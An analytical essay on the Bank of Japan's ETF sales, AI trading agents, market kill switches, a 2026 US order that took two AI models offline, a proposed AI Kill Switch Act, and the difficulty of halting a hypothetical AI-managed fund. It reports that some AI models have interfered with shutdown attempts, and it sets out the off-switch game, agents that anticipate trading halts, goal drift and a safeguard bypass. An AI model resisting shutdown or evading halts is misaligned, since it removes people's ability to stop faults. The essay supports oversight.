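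The reaction to the faster pace in October 2026 is harder to interpret because the Nikkei had already fallen by 3% that morning in a worldwide sell-off of technology shares. Jinrongjie's *日本央行意外加速抛售ETF，股市为何反而解读为正面信号？* (2026) reports that the index recovered slightly after the announcement and closed 2.44% down, and takes this as a sign that the market could absorb the sales. Given the wider sell-off, the small recovery is weak evidence of that. In Cailian Press' *日本央行加快ETF抛售步伐* (2026), Shuji Hosoi, a strategist at Daiwa Securities, gave a better reason for calm, that the sales are still small compared with the trading of major foreign investors.

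The bank can temporarily adjust or pause its sales when market conditions change. The Edge Singapore's unnamed sources expected it to do so in a crisis like that of 2008. A pause is an emergency stop for the wind-down, so it protects the market but keeps the bank in it for longer. The bank can wait because, unlike many of the funds that sold out in August 2007, it has no lender demanding that it cut its positions. But the seven-and-a-half-year freeze in the earlier programme suggests that a temporary pause can easily outlast the crisis that caused it.

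### Pressure to sell faster

Japanese law requires the bank to pay its profits to the government, after certain expenses, so politicians have an interest in how fast it sells its shares. In August 2026 the government approved a plan to cut the sales tax on food from 8% to 1% for two years, which would cost about ¥5tn a year. Daishiro Yamagiwa, a senior member of the ruling party's tax panel, suggested that ETF sales could help cover the cost. He said share prices were so high that "it won't hurt to think about speeding up", according to Reuters' *Bank of Japan's ETF holdings may help fund tax cut* (2026).

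Twelve weeks later the board more than doubled the pace, saying that the first sales had gone smoothly and that stock market trading had grown. Makoto Sakurai, a former board member, thought the bank might have wanted to ease the government's money problems, which could also reduce political resistance to higher interest rates. Ueda said the bank had made the decision independently.

Growth in trading explains only part of the change, because the bank also doubled its share of that trading, from about 0.05% to 0.1%. Politics or the uneventful start to the sales could explain the rest, but nobody outside the bank can know for certain.

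The new pace will not pay for the tax cut. The bank expects to receive ¥2.46tn a year for ETFs that cost it ¥860bn, a profit of about ¥1.6tn. Only about ¥1tn of that profit comes from selling faster. To make a profit of ¥5tn a year at the same prices, the bank would have to sell about ¥7.7tn of ETFs annually. Those sales would still be only about 0.3% of trading, and the bank would finish selling in less than 14 years.

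On 6 November 2026 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that the additional gains from the share sales would support a new special account for crisis management and economic growth. The government plans to issue bonds first and repay them from the gains, according to EconoTimes' *Japan Plans Bridge Bonds* (2026). This could make it harder for the bank to pause its sales if share prices collapse, when it would have good reason to stop, because the government would be counting on the proceeds.

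Losses on government bonds also offset much of the bank's profit on its ETFs. In September 2026 it had an unrealised gain of ¥76.2tn on the ETFs and an unrealised loss of ¥55.2tn on the bonds, according to Jiji Press' *Unrealized Profit on BOJ-Held ETFs Hits Record High* (2026). Selling the ETFs also means giving up their dividends, which came to ¥1.4tn in the 2024 financial year. Nakamura wanted the bank to set aside some of that income, since it has no reserve for a future fall in the ETFs' value and any losses could reduce its payments to the government.

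### Who votes the shares

Someone will have to vote on directors, mergers and pay at the companies in these funds for the next four decades, and the bank leaves this to the firms that manage the ETFs. In 2019 Haruhiko Kuroda, then the bank's governor, said those firms had accepted Japan's Stewardship Code, a set of principles for how investors should oversee companies, and were voting properly.

Under this arrangement, a change in the bank's investment policy doesn't interrupt the companies' oversight. The fund managers kept voting when the bank stopped buying, and they would keep voting if it paused its sales. But the arrangement leaves a very large shareholder with little say over how others use its votes. The newspaper Nikkei argued in September 2025 that the bank's position was a problem for corporate governance and that the bank was right to start selling.

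Shiomura compares the bank with GPIF, Japan's public pension fund, which also relies on outside managers but has itself signed the code and grades the managers on their oversight. Shiomura proposes that the bank do the same and use the grades to help decide which funds to sell, instead of selling each in proportion to the bank's holding of it. The bank would then sell a fund sooner if its manager neglected the companies.

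The benefits are uncertain. Shiomura cites GPIF research in which companies were worth 6% more on average if their managers had discussed their boards with investors, but investors may have chosen better companies to talk to. Shiomura also writes that a 0.01% improvement in the ETFs' value would be worth hundreds of billions of yen. But 0.01% of ¥84tn is about ¥8bn, which might still cover the cost of grading a few fund managers.

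The bank could stop being a shareholder much sooner by transferring its ETFs to a state-owned financial institution. NLI Research Institute wants the government to consider this as part of a scheme to return the gains to the public. The transfer would have little direct effect on the market because no private investor would have to buy the ETFs. But the state would still own the shares, and the new institution would face the same choices about when to sell and who should vote. Because the holding is 7% of the market and not a majority, other shareholders can outvote a careless owner.

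## AI trading agents and the market-wide kill switch under study in 2026

People took months or years to decide when the Bank of Japan would buy and sell. An AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision, could make an investment decision and act on it in seconds. At the end of 2026, there is little sign that many agents trade this way.

In her June speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but warned that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). In November, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* reported that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep human traders in work for a while (St. Clair, 2026). Traders have an interest in that forecast,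 but Breeden described current practice in much the same way.

ESMA has found firms already using AI to produce signals that conventional algorithms turn into orders. Jón Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, distinguishes between a person "in the loop", who makes every decision, and one "on the loop", who supervises an AI and can intervene. In *AI and financial stability* (2025), he judged that much of finance still had people in the loop but was moving towards having them on the loop.

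### What Breeden asked

Breeden's main worry about trading was that AI agents might respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. If they all sold when a price fell, they would make the fall worse. The danger would be greater if the agents' objectives had drifted from the ones their owners gave them.

Breeden also doubted that a person could approve everything an agent does. If an agent proposes 1,000 trades a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, checking them takes more than eight hours. A tired or hurried person may approve trades without reading them, much as Citigroup's trader overrode 711 warnings without reading them in 2022.

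Breeden therefore asked in the speech whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for researchers to explore with simulations. The Bank of England has not adopted such a switch, and Breeden did not say what would trigger it or who would operate it.

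A market-wide kill switch could take at least two forms. It could stop everyone from trading, which would make it a circuit breaker with a new trigger, or it could stop only AI agents and let people keep trading. To stop only agents, exchanges would need to know which orders came from them, and it is unclear how exchanges should treat an order that a conventional algorithm sent on an AI's advice.

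Both designs have a problem with the trigger, because a computer can detect within a second that an index has fallen 7%, but somebody has to investigate to learn that a faulty model caused it. Knight's staff could not find the fault in their router in 45 minutes.

One of the simulations is Project Logos, which the Bank of England runs with Germany's central bank and two research centres of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), researchers will have AI agents based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, manage portfolios in a simulated market. They will compare the agents' choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less alike. In June 2026, the BIS described the project as ongoing and gave no results.

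### Do AI investors follow the crowd?

Two earlier experiments offer some evidence. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether AI agents herd, meaning they ignore their own information and copy other investors. They repeated other economists' experiment, replacing the original 32 finance professionals in London with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro.

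The participants trade an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. They trade one after another, each seeing the earlier trades, and the price adjusts after each trade. Hansen and Lee call a decision rational if the trader buys on a good signal and sells on a bad one.

| Version of the market | Rational decisions, people | Rational decisions, AI agents |
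|---|---|---|
| Price fully reflects earlier trades | 46% | 61% |
| Price adjusts too slowly | 51% | 97% |

In the first version, following one's own signal is always best. In the second, copying other traders can be better, because if several informed traders have bought and the price has barely moved, the asset may be cheap even for someone with a bad signal. Copying would have been the better choice in over a third of the AI agents' decisions, but they never did it.

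The agents mostly avoided herding because they ignored the other traders. With a bad signal, they valued the asset at 0.3 × 100 = 30. In one session the price had fallen to 15.52, and two agents were willing to buy even on a bad signal because 30 is more than 15.52. But the price was low because others had sold, probably on bad signals of their own. Combining that information with another bad signal gives:

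(0.3 × 0.1552) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1552 + 0.7 × 0.8448) ≈ 0.07

The asset was therefore worth about 7, and the agents were offering to pay twice that.

A firm that trained its agents to make more money might bring back herding. When Hansen and Lee told the agents when copying was optimal, they copied in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money.

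Small changes could also cause the agents to make mistakes. When Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected, so newer models may not have this weakness. All four models are now well behind the best available, so the results are limited evidence about agents in 2026.

The experiment also did not test the situation that worried Breeden, because each agent had its own signal. Suppose 100 agents receive separate signals that are each right 70% of the time. About 70 agents trade in the right direction and 30 in the wrong one, so their errors partly cancel out. If all 100 instead read the same equally reliable news story, they all trade the same way, and 30% of the time they are all wrong. None has copied another, so every decision is rational by Hansen and Lee's definition.

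### A fund that investors can leave

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank, studied a situation in which investors have a better reason to care what others do. A fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose to redeem, or take their money out early. Anyone who redeems receives 1. Anyone who stays receives:

2 × *θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*) ÷ (50 − *W*)

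Here *θ* is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1, and *W* is the number of investors who redeem. The 1.25 is there because a fund selling in a hurry must give up $1.25 of assets to raise $1.

If *θ* is 0.6 and nobody redeems, staying pays 1.2, so everyone should stay. If the other 29 investors redeem, staying pays only 0.79, so the last investor should redeem too. Either outcome can sustain itself when *θ* is between 0.5 and about 0.77. Below that range everyone should redeem, and above it everyone should stay.

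Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of AI investor. One used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method, and practised over 500,000 rounds. The other consisted of separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that reasons through a problem before answering. Both behaved correctly when the fund was very weak or very strong, but they behaved differently when its strength was between those extremes.

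| Situation | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows *θ* | All switch from redeeming to staying at about the same point | Some redeem while others stay |
| The fund might pay nothing at all | Redeem far too often | Hardly change |
| Each investor sees a slightly inaccurate private estimate of *θ* | Some redeem when they should all stay | Redeem below roughly the level that theory predicts |

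The second row comes from what psychologists call the hot stove effect, in which someone who has been burned once avoids the stove even when it is cold. Suppose that, if nobody redeems, the fund pays 2 with 60% probability and otherwise nothing, so staying is worth 1.2 on average. After each round, the Q-learning investor moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result. Two failures in a row, which happen 16% of the time, reduce the estimate from 1.2 to 1.08 and then to 0.97. Redeeming for 1 now looks better, and an investor that redeems stops getting the results that would correct its estimate.

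The language models posed a different problem, because identical copies with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do. Each copy's decision was reasonable given its belief, but it was hard to predict how many investors would leave.

Hansen and Lee's results suggest that AI investors could make markets calmer, while Anand and colleagues found new ways for AI to make a fund fragile. The results differ mostly because the two studies used different games. In Hansen and Lee's game, other traders matter only as a source of information, so an agent that ignores them loses some profit but does not start a panic. In the game Anand and colleagues used, each withdrawal directly hurts the investors who stay.

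Both results count against the simplest version of Breeden's fear, that copies of one language model always act alike. But the Q-learning investors did move together, and trading firms already use this general kind of learning. Neither experiment included a kill switch or trading halt, so neither tested whether one would help.

### Faster runs

Danielsson and the economist Andreas Uthemann expect AI to calm small disturbances and make big crises worse. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, modelled investors who must either stay or "run", by selling assets or withdrawing funding. A crisis occurs if more of them run than the financial system can withstand. When investors have very accurate information, they all run if the system's resilience is below this threshold:

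threshold = (*c* ÷ *b*) × [(1 − *μ*) × *p* + *μ*]

Staying costs *c* and pays *b* if there is no crisis. A share *μ* of investors are AI. A person who tries to run gets out in time with probability *p*, while an AI always does.

Suppose *c* ÷ *b* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.6. The threshold is 0.30 with only human investors and 0.40 if half are AI. A system that could survive the exit of 35% of its investors would therefore be safe with only human investors but suffer a run if half were AI. These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that AI investors are better at escaping, but the example shows how speed alone can make a market more fragile.

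Danielsson and Uthemann think such a crisis could take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. They also doubt that trading halts would contain it, because AI systems might anticipate a halt and move their trades to other markets.

### Danielsson's objection to switching off

In a presentation to bank supervisors in December 2025, Danielsson argued that authorities cannot simply turn AI systems off. Once a financial system depends on AI, a shutdown might cause more disruption than the fault it was meant to stop. Many AI systems at different institutions also interact, so stopping one affects the others.

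Danielsson gave no worked example, but the flash crash of 2010 is a good one, since shares kept falling after market makers switched off their own programs. In a more recent case from outside trading, a June 2026 US government order meant to keep two AI models away from attackers led their developer to take them offline. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, wrote that this hurt the people who defend computer systems.

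*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) proposes that central banks prepare loans that start automatically when market indicators reach a preset level. Banks, and perhaps other large firms, would get the money immediately but would have to pledge assets worth more than the loan.

Suppose a fund holds bonds that normally trade at $100 and expects a panic to push them to $70, so it has a reason to sell at $85 before everyone else does. If the central bank has promised to lend $90 against each bond, the fund can raise cash without selling. Other funds know this too, so they have less reason to expect a panic. The promise could therefore prevent a run even if nobody borrows.

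The facility would also encourage firms to keep less cash, and the public could lose money if the bonds were worth less than the loans. Traders might deliberately push prices towards the trigger. Danielsson acknowledges that a badly designed facility would invite this kind of gaming.

Automatic lending addresses panic among investors but does not stop a faulty program. If Knight Capital had been able to borrow from a central bank in 2012, its router would have kept buying. A market might need both a lender to address panic and a kill switch to stop faulty programs.

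### The case for a switch

The main advantage of a kill switch, as Knight's failure showed, is that it can stop trading before anyone understands the fault. This matters more as AI agents trade faster.

Danielsson's point about dependence also supports building a switch early. If trading firms still use agents mainly for research, stopping those agents would cause little disruption today. Firms could keep it that way by maintaining a simpler system that takes over when the AI stops, and by practising the switchover. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, who prefers to think of a kill switch as a set of actions that can stop, isolate and "safely degrade" a system.

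An exchange can cancel a trading agent's orders on the exchange's own computers, which the agent does not control, so the worry that an AI will adapt to a shutdown is only partly convincing for trading. The agent could still sell before an expected halt or trade a similar asset elsewhere, so exchanges would have to coordinate, as American exchanges have done since 2010.

Somebody also has to be willing to use the switch. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is technically easy: "You literally unplug a cable." But a company that stops its own system loses business to competitors, so it has a reason to delay, while an exchange with its own kill function can act without waiting for the company.

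Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could be made to run only while they receive a regular message from the authorities. A network failure could not disable this switch, but it could accidentally shut down a healthy system, which would be dangerous if the portfolio needed constant attention.

### The off-switch game

In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyzes mathematically when an agent would have a reason to let people stop it. In the paper's model, an agent is considering an action its owner may or may not want. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to stop it.

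Suppose two agents are each deciding whether to sell a company's shares. The sale would be worth $10m to the owner, unless the owner secretly plans to take over the company, in which case it would do $10m of harm. One agent puts the chance that the sale is good at 60%, and the other puts it at 100%.

| Choice | Expected value to the unsure agent | Expected value to the certain agent |
|---|---|---|
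| Sell at once | 0.6 × $10m − 0.4 × $10m = $2m | $10m |
| Switch itself off | $0 | $0 |
| Let the owner decide | 0.6 × $10m + 0.4 × $0 = $6m | $10m |

The unsure agent gains $4m by letting the owner decide, because the owner will block the sale only if it is harmful, while the certain agent gains nothing. If the certain agent believes the owner chooses wrongly 10% of the time, it expects only $9m from asking and prefers to sell at once. The unsure agent would still expect $5m from asking the same owner.

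Asking the owner helps only if the owner has information that the agent lacks. An agent may be uncertain whether a share price will rise, but its owner may have no better idea. Asking is useful when the agent is uncertain about what the owner wants. An agent with a fixed instruction to maximise profit has no such uncertainty, even if it is very uncertain about the market. The owner also needs time to answer, which a fast-moving market may not allow.

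### Who may order an AI shutdown

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described the practical effect as a global kill switch.

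The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought it had probably relied on export controls, which allow the department to impose a licence requirement by letter. It is unclear whether the controls cover people who use a model over the internet, since the model never leaves the company's servers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented.

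The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow method that revealed a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

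No independent body was responsible for deciding who was right. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, with protections against political favouritism.

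The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic cooperated instead of going to court, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains, so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

On 23 July two members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require large AI developers to be able to shut down their systems, and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order them to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

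The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. This could be an AI system interfering with a shutdown, pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or killing at least ten people or causing $100m of economic damage through unintended conduct. Incidents during structured testing would not count, so the bill would probably not have authorised the June order, which followed a tester's discovery.

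A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost it up to $20m a day.

The bill was still in committee in mid-September, when the British government rejected calls for a kill switch of its own, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US*. In October, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) wrote in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it was still unclear who should trigger such a switch, what it should shut off and when that would be justified.

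The American bill could affect trading a great deal, although it does not mention it. It applies to companies that offer AI to others and earn at least $500m a year from it. The bill would not cover a hedge fund that runs an agent only for itself, but it might cover the company that supplies the underlying model. A shutdown order to that supplier would simultaneously stop the agents of every fund that relied on the model, while leaving the funds' pending orders live and their positions open.

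Under the bill, the secretary would consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the detailed rules. A supplier that receives an order would have to notify its users as soon as practicable, but the bill does not guarantee them any warning before their agents stop. A fund without a backup might have to find people to manage its portfolio the same day.

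## Why a manager that owns most of the economy is harder to halt

A hedge fund that loses its AI model can sell its shares and leave the market within days or weeks, but a fund that owned most of the economy could not, because it would be selling most of the economy's assets. Such a fund is hypothetical, so the argument about halting it rests on invented numbers and inferences from smaller cases.

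### Sixty per cent and forty per cent

Suppose a country's companies, factories and commercial land are worth $10tn. A public fund with an AI manager owns $6tn of this, and everyone else in the country owns the other $4tn. The government stops trusting the manager and wants the fund to sell everything.

To buy the fund out, everyone else would need $6tn, which is 1.5 times all the capital they own. If the fund's share is *s*, they need *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) times what they have:

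| Fund's share of the capital | What the others would need, as a multiple of their own capital |
|---|---|
| 7% (roughly the Bank of Japan's share of its stock market) | 0.08 |
| 30% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 9 |

Cutting the price only helps buyers whose wealth is in something other than these shares, such as foreign assets. If share prices halve, the fund's stake costs $3tn, but the other investors' capital falls to $2tn, so they still need 1.5 times what they have.

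Households could buy the fund's stake out of their savings. If national income is $2tn a year and they save 10% of it, this would take 30 years, provided they put none of their savings into anything new.

This calculation assumes that the fund keeps the money. If it sells $100bn of shares and pays the proceeds to citizens, they can spend the same $100bn on the next batch, and so on until the fund has no shares left. The citizens have then in effect received the shares for free, so the fund might as well hand them out directly.

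The realistic exits are therefore foreign buyers, free distribution to citizens, or a new manager.

Foreign buyers would bring money from outside, but few are big enough. Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026) valued Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, at $2.3tn. With few exceptions, that fund is not allowed to own more than 10% of a listed company, so even if every company in the imaginary country were listed, it could buy only about $1tn of the $6tn. Selling to foreigners would also leave the seller with $6tn of foreign money, which somebody would have to manage.

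Giving the shares away requires no buyers at first. Each of 50 million citizens would receive shares worth $120,000. But if they tried to sell a quarter of the shares in the first year, they would be offering $1.5tn of shares to a population that saves $200bn a year.

Appointing a new manager requires no buyers, because the fund keeps its shares and transfers only the authority to make decisions. This is the only exit that could happen in a day, and only if a replacement is ready.

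### How far Norway's fund is from this

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the state's oil revenue. At the end of September 2026 it was worth NOK 22,014bn and held shares in about 7,100 companies, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Current market value* (2026). Its average stake in the world's listed companies was 1.5%.

| | Norway's fund | The imaginary fund |
|---|---|---|
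| Share of the companies | 1.5% on average | 60% |
| Location of its investments | Entirely abroad | At home |
| What other owners would need to buy it out | 1.5% of what they own | 150% of what they own |
| Payments to its owner | No net withdrawals in 2025 or the first half of 2026 | $240bn a year to citizens |
| Who decides | People, with help from AI models | An AI manager |

Where a fund invests matters as much as its size. If Norway's fund, which invests abroad, froze tomorrow, Norwegian companies would have the same owners as before, and the foreign companies it invests in would still have owners for the other 98.5% of their shares.

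The fund is also a long way from having an AI manager. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Strategy 25 close out report* lists uses of AI such as researching companies, predicting index changes and producing signals, and describes AI as support for investment decisions.

### Decisions that have deadlines

The owner of a company has to keep making decisions. Norway's fund voted on 75,757 resolutions at 6,899 shareholder meetings in the first half of 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026). That is more than 400 resolutions a day. The fund holds about 1.5% of the shares, so its vote can rarely have decided the result, whereas an owner with 60% decides every ordinary vote.

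If the 60% owner stopped voting, somebody else would gain control wherever a majority of the votes cast is enough, because anyone with just over 20% of the shares could outvote the rest of the remaining 40%. Where company rules require half of all shares to be present, the meeting could not take place. Shibusawa and Poggi (2025), in *The Bank of Japan Must Define a Strategy for Its ETF Holdings*, wrote of the Bank of Japan's much smaller holding that "silence is not neutrality", because giving no guidance on votes supports the status quo.

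Companies also need new capital, sometimes urgently. If a bank has lost money and must raise $5bn within a week to stay open, its owners would normally contribute in proportion to their stakes, so a fund that owns 60% would provide $3bn. During a freeze, the other shareholders or the government would have to provide all $5bn. The problem is milder for a healthy company. If a company worth $10bn sells $1bn of new shares and the fund buys none, the fund's stake falls from 60% to about 55%.

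Companies must also refinance their loans as they fall due. If they owe $2tn in total and a fifth of it matures each year, they have to refinance $100bn during a three-month freeze. Their finance departments can do this without asking a shareholder, but lenders may charge more if it is unclear who will control the borrower in six months.

Citizens would still expect their monthly payments during a halt. If the fund's companies pay it 4% of their value a year, it can pay each citizen $400 a month, or $20bn a month in total. A simple program could repeat the last payment every month during the halt. If a recession then cut the fund's income by 20%, the fund would receive $16bn a month while still paying out $20bn, and a cash reserve of $24bn would cover the shortfall for six months.

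### Who would notice a mistake

Norway's government can compare its fund's returns with those of an index that the finance ministry chose. In the third quarter of 2026 the fund lost about 0.5%, which Jornal Económico reported was 0.18 percentage points worse than the index. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the fund, values 98% of the portfolio using market prices or other market data. The comparison is informative because other investors largely set those prices.

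A manager that owned 60% of the economy would influence share prices far more than a smaller owner would. Suppose the AI manager wrongly decides that a steel company's shares are worth $12 when the company's prospects justify only $8. It buys until the price reaches $12, which also raises the value of the shares it already owned, so the mistake appears in its accounts as a profit.

Sceptical investors could sell their own shares, but after that they could push the price down only by borrowing shares and selling those. The biggest potential lender would be the fund itself. (Norway's fund had lent out NOK 1,373bn of shares in June 2026.)

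A comparison with the whole market would also understate the error, because the fund is most of the market:

market return = 0.6 × the fund's return + 0.4 × everyone else's return

If the fund holds 60% of the market and earns 4% while everyone else earns 5%, the market earns 4.4%, so the fund seems to be only 0.4 points behind. A supervisor who knows this can compare the fund with the other investors directly. The understated gap is therefore a smaller problem than the distorted prices, which affect both comparisons.

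Much of a country's capital might have no market price. Norway's fund has to estimate the value of its unlisted property, its wind and solar projects and a few shares that have stopped trading. It valued its Russian shares at NOK 1.4bn in both December 2025 and June 2026. That estimate may be reasonable, but nobody can test it by selling the shares.

A supervisor would still have evidence from outside the fund. Foreign companies in the same industry might produce steel more cheaply, exporters might lose customers, and shops might run short of goods. These signs would probably take months or years to appear, and the fund's staff could blame them on something else, as AXA Rosenberg's staff blamed market volatility.

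### When the fund owns the exchange

Brokers, exchanges and clearing houses can act against a malfunctioning firm today because the firm does not control them. A fund that owned most of the economy might own 60% of each, and its AI manager would vote on who ran them.

Owning most of the economy could weaken a stop even if the AI manager had no plan to resist one. An exchange's chief executive with a minute to decide whether to cut off the majority shareholder would have a reason to wait for more information. Banks it owned might be just as slow to report a suspicious payment. Knight found an independent buyer, Goldman Sachs, in its emergency, but the fund could not do the same if it also owned most of the banks.

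The law could remove much of this obstacle. Parliament could ban the fund from owning exchanges, clearing houses and the largest banks, or give its votes on those shares to someone else. These companies are a small part of most economies, so citizens would give up little income. Norway's fund largely avoids the problem through its 10% limit and its ban on investing at home.

### Announcing the halt

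While a halt at a trading firm worries its customers and lenders, 50 million people would see a halt at this fund as a sign that something might be wrong with the source of their monthly payments. Many would start saving in case the payments stopped.

If each person saved $100 of the $400 for three months, spending would fall by $15bn, or 3% of the country's income for the quarter, before anyone had missed a payment. Companies would sell less, so the fund's income would fall too.

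Whoever had the authority to order a halt would know this and might delay, or try to keep the halt secret. Both are dangerous when the manager is making a slow error. The government could instead announce the halt together with a guarantee of the payments for three months. The guarantee would cost at most $60bn, if the fund received nothing during that time, and probably far less.

### The case for standing still

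There is a good argument that this exaggerates the difficulty. An owner with no debts can do nothing for as long as it likes. Companies have their own directors and managers, who don't ask the shareholders before they pay wages or order materials. A freeze doesn't change who owns the shares, so nobody has to find $6tn. On this view, a government could stop an economy-owning fund more safely than it could stop a heavily indebted hedge fund.

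Norway's sovereign wealth fund offers some evidence that companies can operate without contact from an investor. It held 2,058 meetings with companies in the first half of 2026, so at least 70% of the companies it owned had no meeting with it in that period. They presumably carried on as usual.

Most of this argument is right, and it shows that a quick sale is unnecessary. But a fund can fail the "no debts" condition without being heavily indebted. In June 2026 Norway's fund had liabilities of NOK 2.1tn, mostly borrowing secured on its own investments. It had also lent NOK 1.5tn on similar terms, so this was not the heavy net borrowing that ruined funds in 2007. A freeze on all transactions could still make the fund break contracts that it could easily afford to honour.

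Companies' managers may also depend on the AI more than the argument assumes. If they use the same system to set prices or order supplies, switching it off would disrupt their work too, which is the kind of dependence Danielsson warned about. And managers who can run a company for a month without an owner may run it badly if nobody can dismiss them for three years.

### Four and a half months without the New York Stock Exchange

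On 31 July 1914, as the First World War began, the governors of the New York Stock Exchange voted to suspend trading, less than 15 minutes before the opening. They did not reopen the floor to share trading until 12 December. Silber (2003), in *What Happened to Liquidity When World War I Shut the NYSE?*, studied what investors did in the meantime.

Europeans owned large amounts of American shares and bonds and were expected to sell them to pay for the war. In an interview with Sternbusiness, a magazine from New York University's business school, Silber argued that the exchange closed because of concern about gold, rather than to prevent a collapse in prices, which is the usual explanation. Foreign sellers could exchange their dollars for gold and ship it home, just when the United States needed it to set up its new central bank. Silber credits the decision to the Treasury Secretary, William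 McAdoo, although the exchange's president, Henry Noble, denied that outsiders had forced the members to close.

Trading soon resumed outdoors, in New Street, behind the exchange.

| | The exchange before it closed | New Street |
|---|---|---|
| Shares traded per day | About 250,000, in the same companies | 8,000–12,000 on average from September to November |
| Average gap between buying and selling prices | 1.34% | 2.47% |

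At its height, about 35 brokers worked there, and they traded only in cash. Prices were about 2.5% below the exchange's last closing prices in September and nearly 9% below by late October.

From 12 August the exchange let its members trade through its clearing house, but at no less than the closing prices of 30 July. When New Street's prices fell well below that minimum, few buyers would pay it and business at the clearing house almost stopped, so the official price was of little use to owners who needed to sell. For the typical share, New Street's selling price was below the minimum on more than 60% of the days Silber studied.

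Noble persuaded the leading newspapers not to publish New Street's prices regularly. The *Morning Telegraph*, which mainly covered theatre and horse racing, printed them anyway. It did not depend on Wall Street for its usual news, so the exchange had little influence over it. In a country where one fund owned most of the newspapers, an outside price might have been harder to find.

New Street's prices are weaker evidence than they seem for Silber's conclusion that prices would not have collapsed if the exchange had stayed open. The study's prices begin on 25 August, more than three weeks after the closure. Silber also says Europeans found it difficult to sell in a cash market, so New Street's prices left out much of the selling that the closure was meant to prevent.

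The rest of the economy kept working while the exchange was closed in 1914. Railways still ran, and companies could still hold meetings and borrow. Noble (1915), in *The New York Stock Exchange in the Crisis of 1914*, had wondered how long banks would hold off calling in loans secured on shares that no longer had a price. The banks seem to have been patient, since Noble mentions only one firm failing and the New York Times counted three, compared with more than 30 New York firms in the panic of 1873.

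This took a lot of work from people outside the exchange. Congress let banks issue emergency currency, and the quantity of national bank notes nearly doubled between August and October. Bankers arranged a rescue of New York City, which owed large sums to Britain. The government insured merchant ships so that exports could bring in gold. Silber compares the closure to a tourniquet, which stops the bleeding but has to come off once somebody has treated the wound.

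Even when it reopened, the exchange set minimum prices so that bad news from the war would not force it to consider closing again, as Noble explained in a passage quoted in *The stock market crash*.

The 1914 closure of the stock exchange is good evidence that an economy can survive for months with little trading in shares, but much weaker evidence that it could survive a freeze on its largest owner. Shareholders in 1914 lost their usual place to sell, but they could still vote, lend money and rescue a company. If a government froze a fund that owned most of the economy, the exchange might stay open while the largest shareholder could do none of these things.

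### Stops that could still work

A government could freeze the AI manager's new decisions and let the payments continue. This is the quickest stop and doesn't require buyers for the holdings. But it would leave any mistake already in the holdings uncorrected, and any mistake in the payments would keep repeating. It would also require a small group of people with the authority to vote the shares and put money into failing companies. Otherwise, the deadlines for those decisions would pass with nobody responsible.

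Limiting how fast the holdings may change would reduce the damage from a fault even before anybody noticed it, which is valuable when outside checks are weak. If the manager could move no more than 1% of the fund, or $60bn, each month, a fault that went undetected for six months could affect at most $360bn of trades. If those trades were mispriced by 10%, the fund would lose $36bn, or 0.6% of its value.

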